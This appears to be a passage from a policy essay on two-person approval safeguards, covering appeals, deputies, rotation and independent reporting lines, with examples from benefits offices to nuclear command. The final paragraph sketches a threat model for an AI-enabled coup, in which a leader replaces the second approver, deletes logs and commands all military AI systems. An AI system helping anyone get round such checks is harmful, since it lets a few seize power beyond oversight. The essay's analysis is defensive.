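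People need a way to appeal against refusals and delays, because most appeal systems only start once someone has received a decision. If the approver has left a case for more than ten days, the agency could send it to another official. Both measures would take staff time. If one approver wrongly blocks 48 awards a day, half of those claimants appeal and each appeal takes 20 minutes, the agency needs one more person working full time. People also cannot appeal over an output if the approver has hidden its existence.

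A deputy can keep approvals going when the named approver is ill, but can also make it easier to get a bad output approved. If staff can take a refused output to the deputy without mentioning the refusal, approval from either person is enough. This is the "either of two" rule, under which 36 per cent of bad outputs get through instead of 20. The deputy should see any earlier refusal and have to explain in writing why it was wrong before approving the output.

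Rotation limits how much one biased or corrupt approver can do. If five officials share the work equally and the software assigns cases at random, an applicant who has bribed one of them has a one in five chance of reaching that person. Rotation can also limit experience, since an official who approves a type of case one week in five may learn to recognise its usual errors more slowly. Random assignment within a small specialist team would partly avoid this.

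All these measures work better if neither approver can dismiss, promote or instruct the other. A defence secretary who must confirm a president's order fails this test. A second approver from another department would be more independent, though the two departments might block each other's work out of rivalry. The rules should therefore specify what happens if the approvers disagree. A benefits office can keep paying the claimant until a third person decides, and an air force can hold its fire. A country that believes nuclear missiles are approaching has no equally safe choice, so requiring a second approver makes more sense for a first strike than for retaliation.

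Of these safeguards, separate reporting lines are also the most relevant to preventing an AI-enabled coup. An appeal would not constrain a leader who could replace the second approver, delete the log and give orders to every military AI system. Parliament could make such control harder to gain by putting different systems under different officials and requiring its own consent before anyone combines them.
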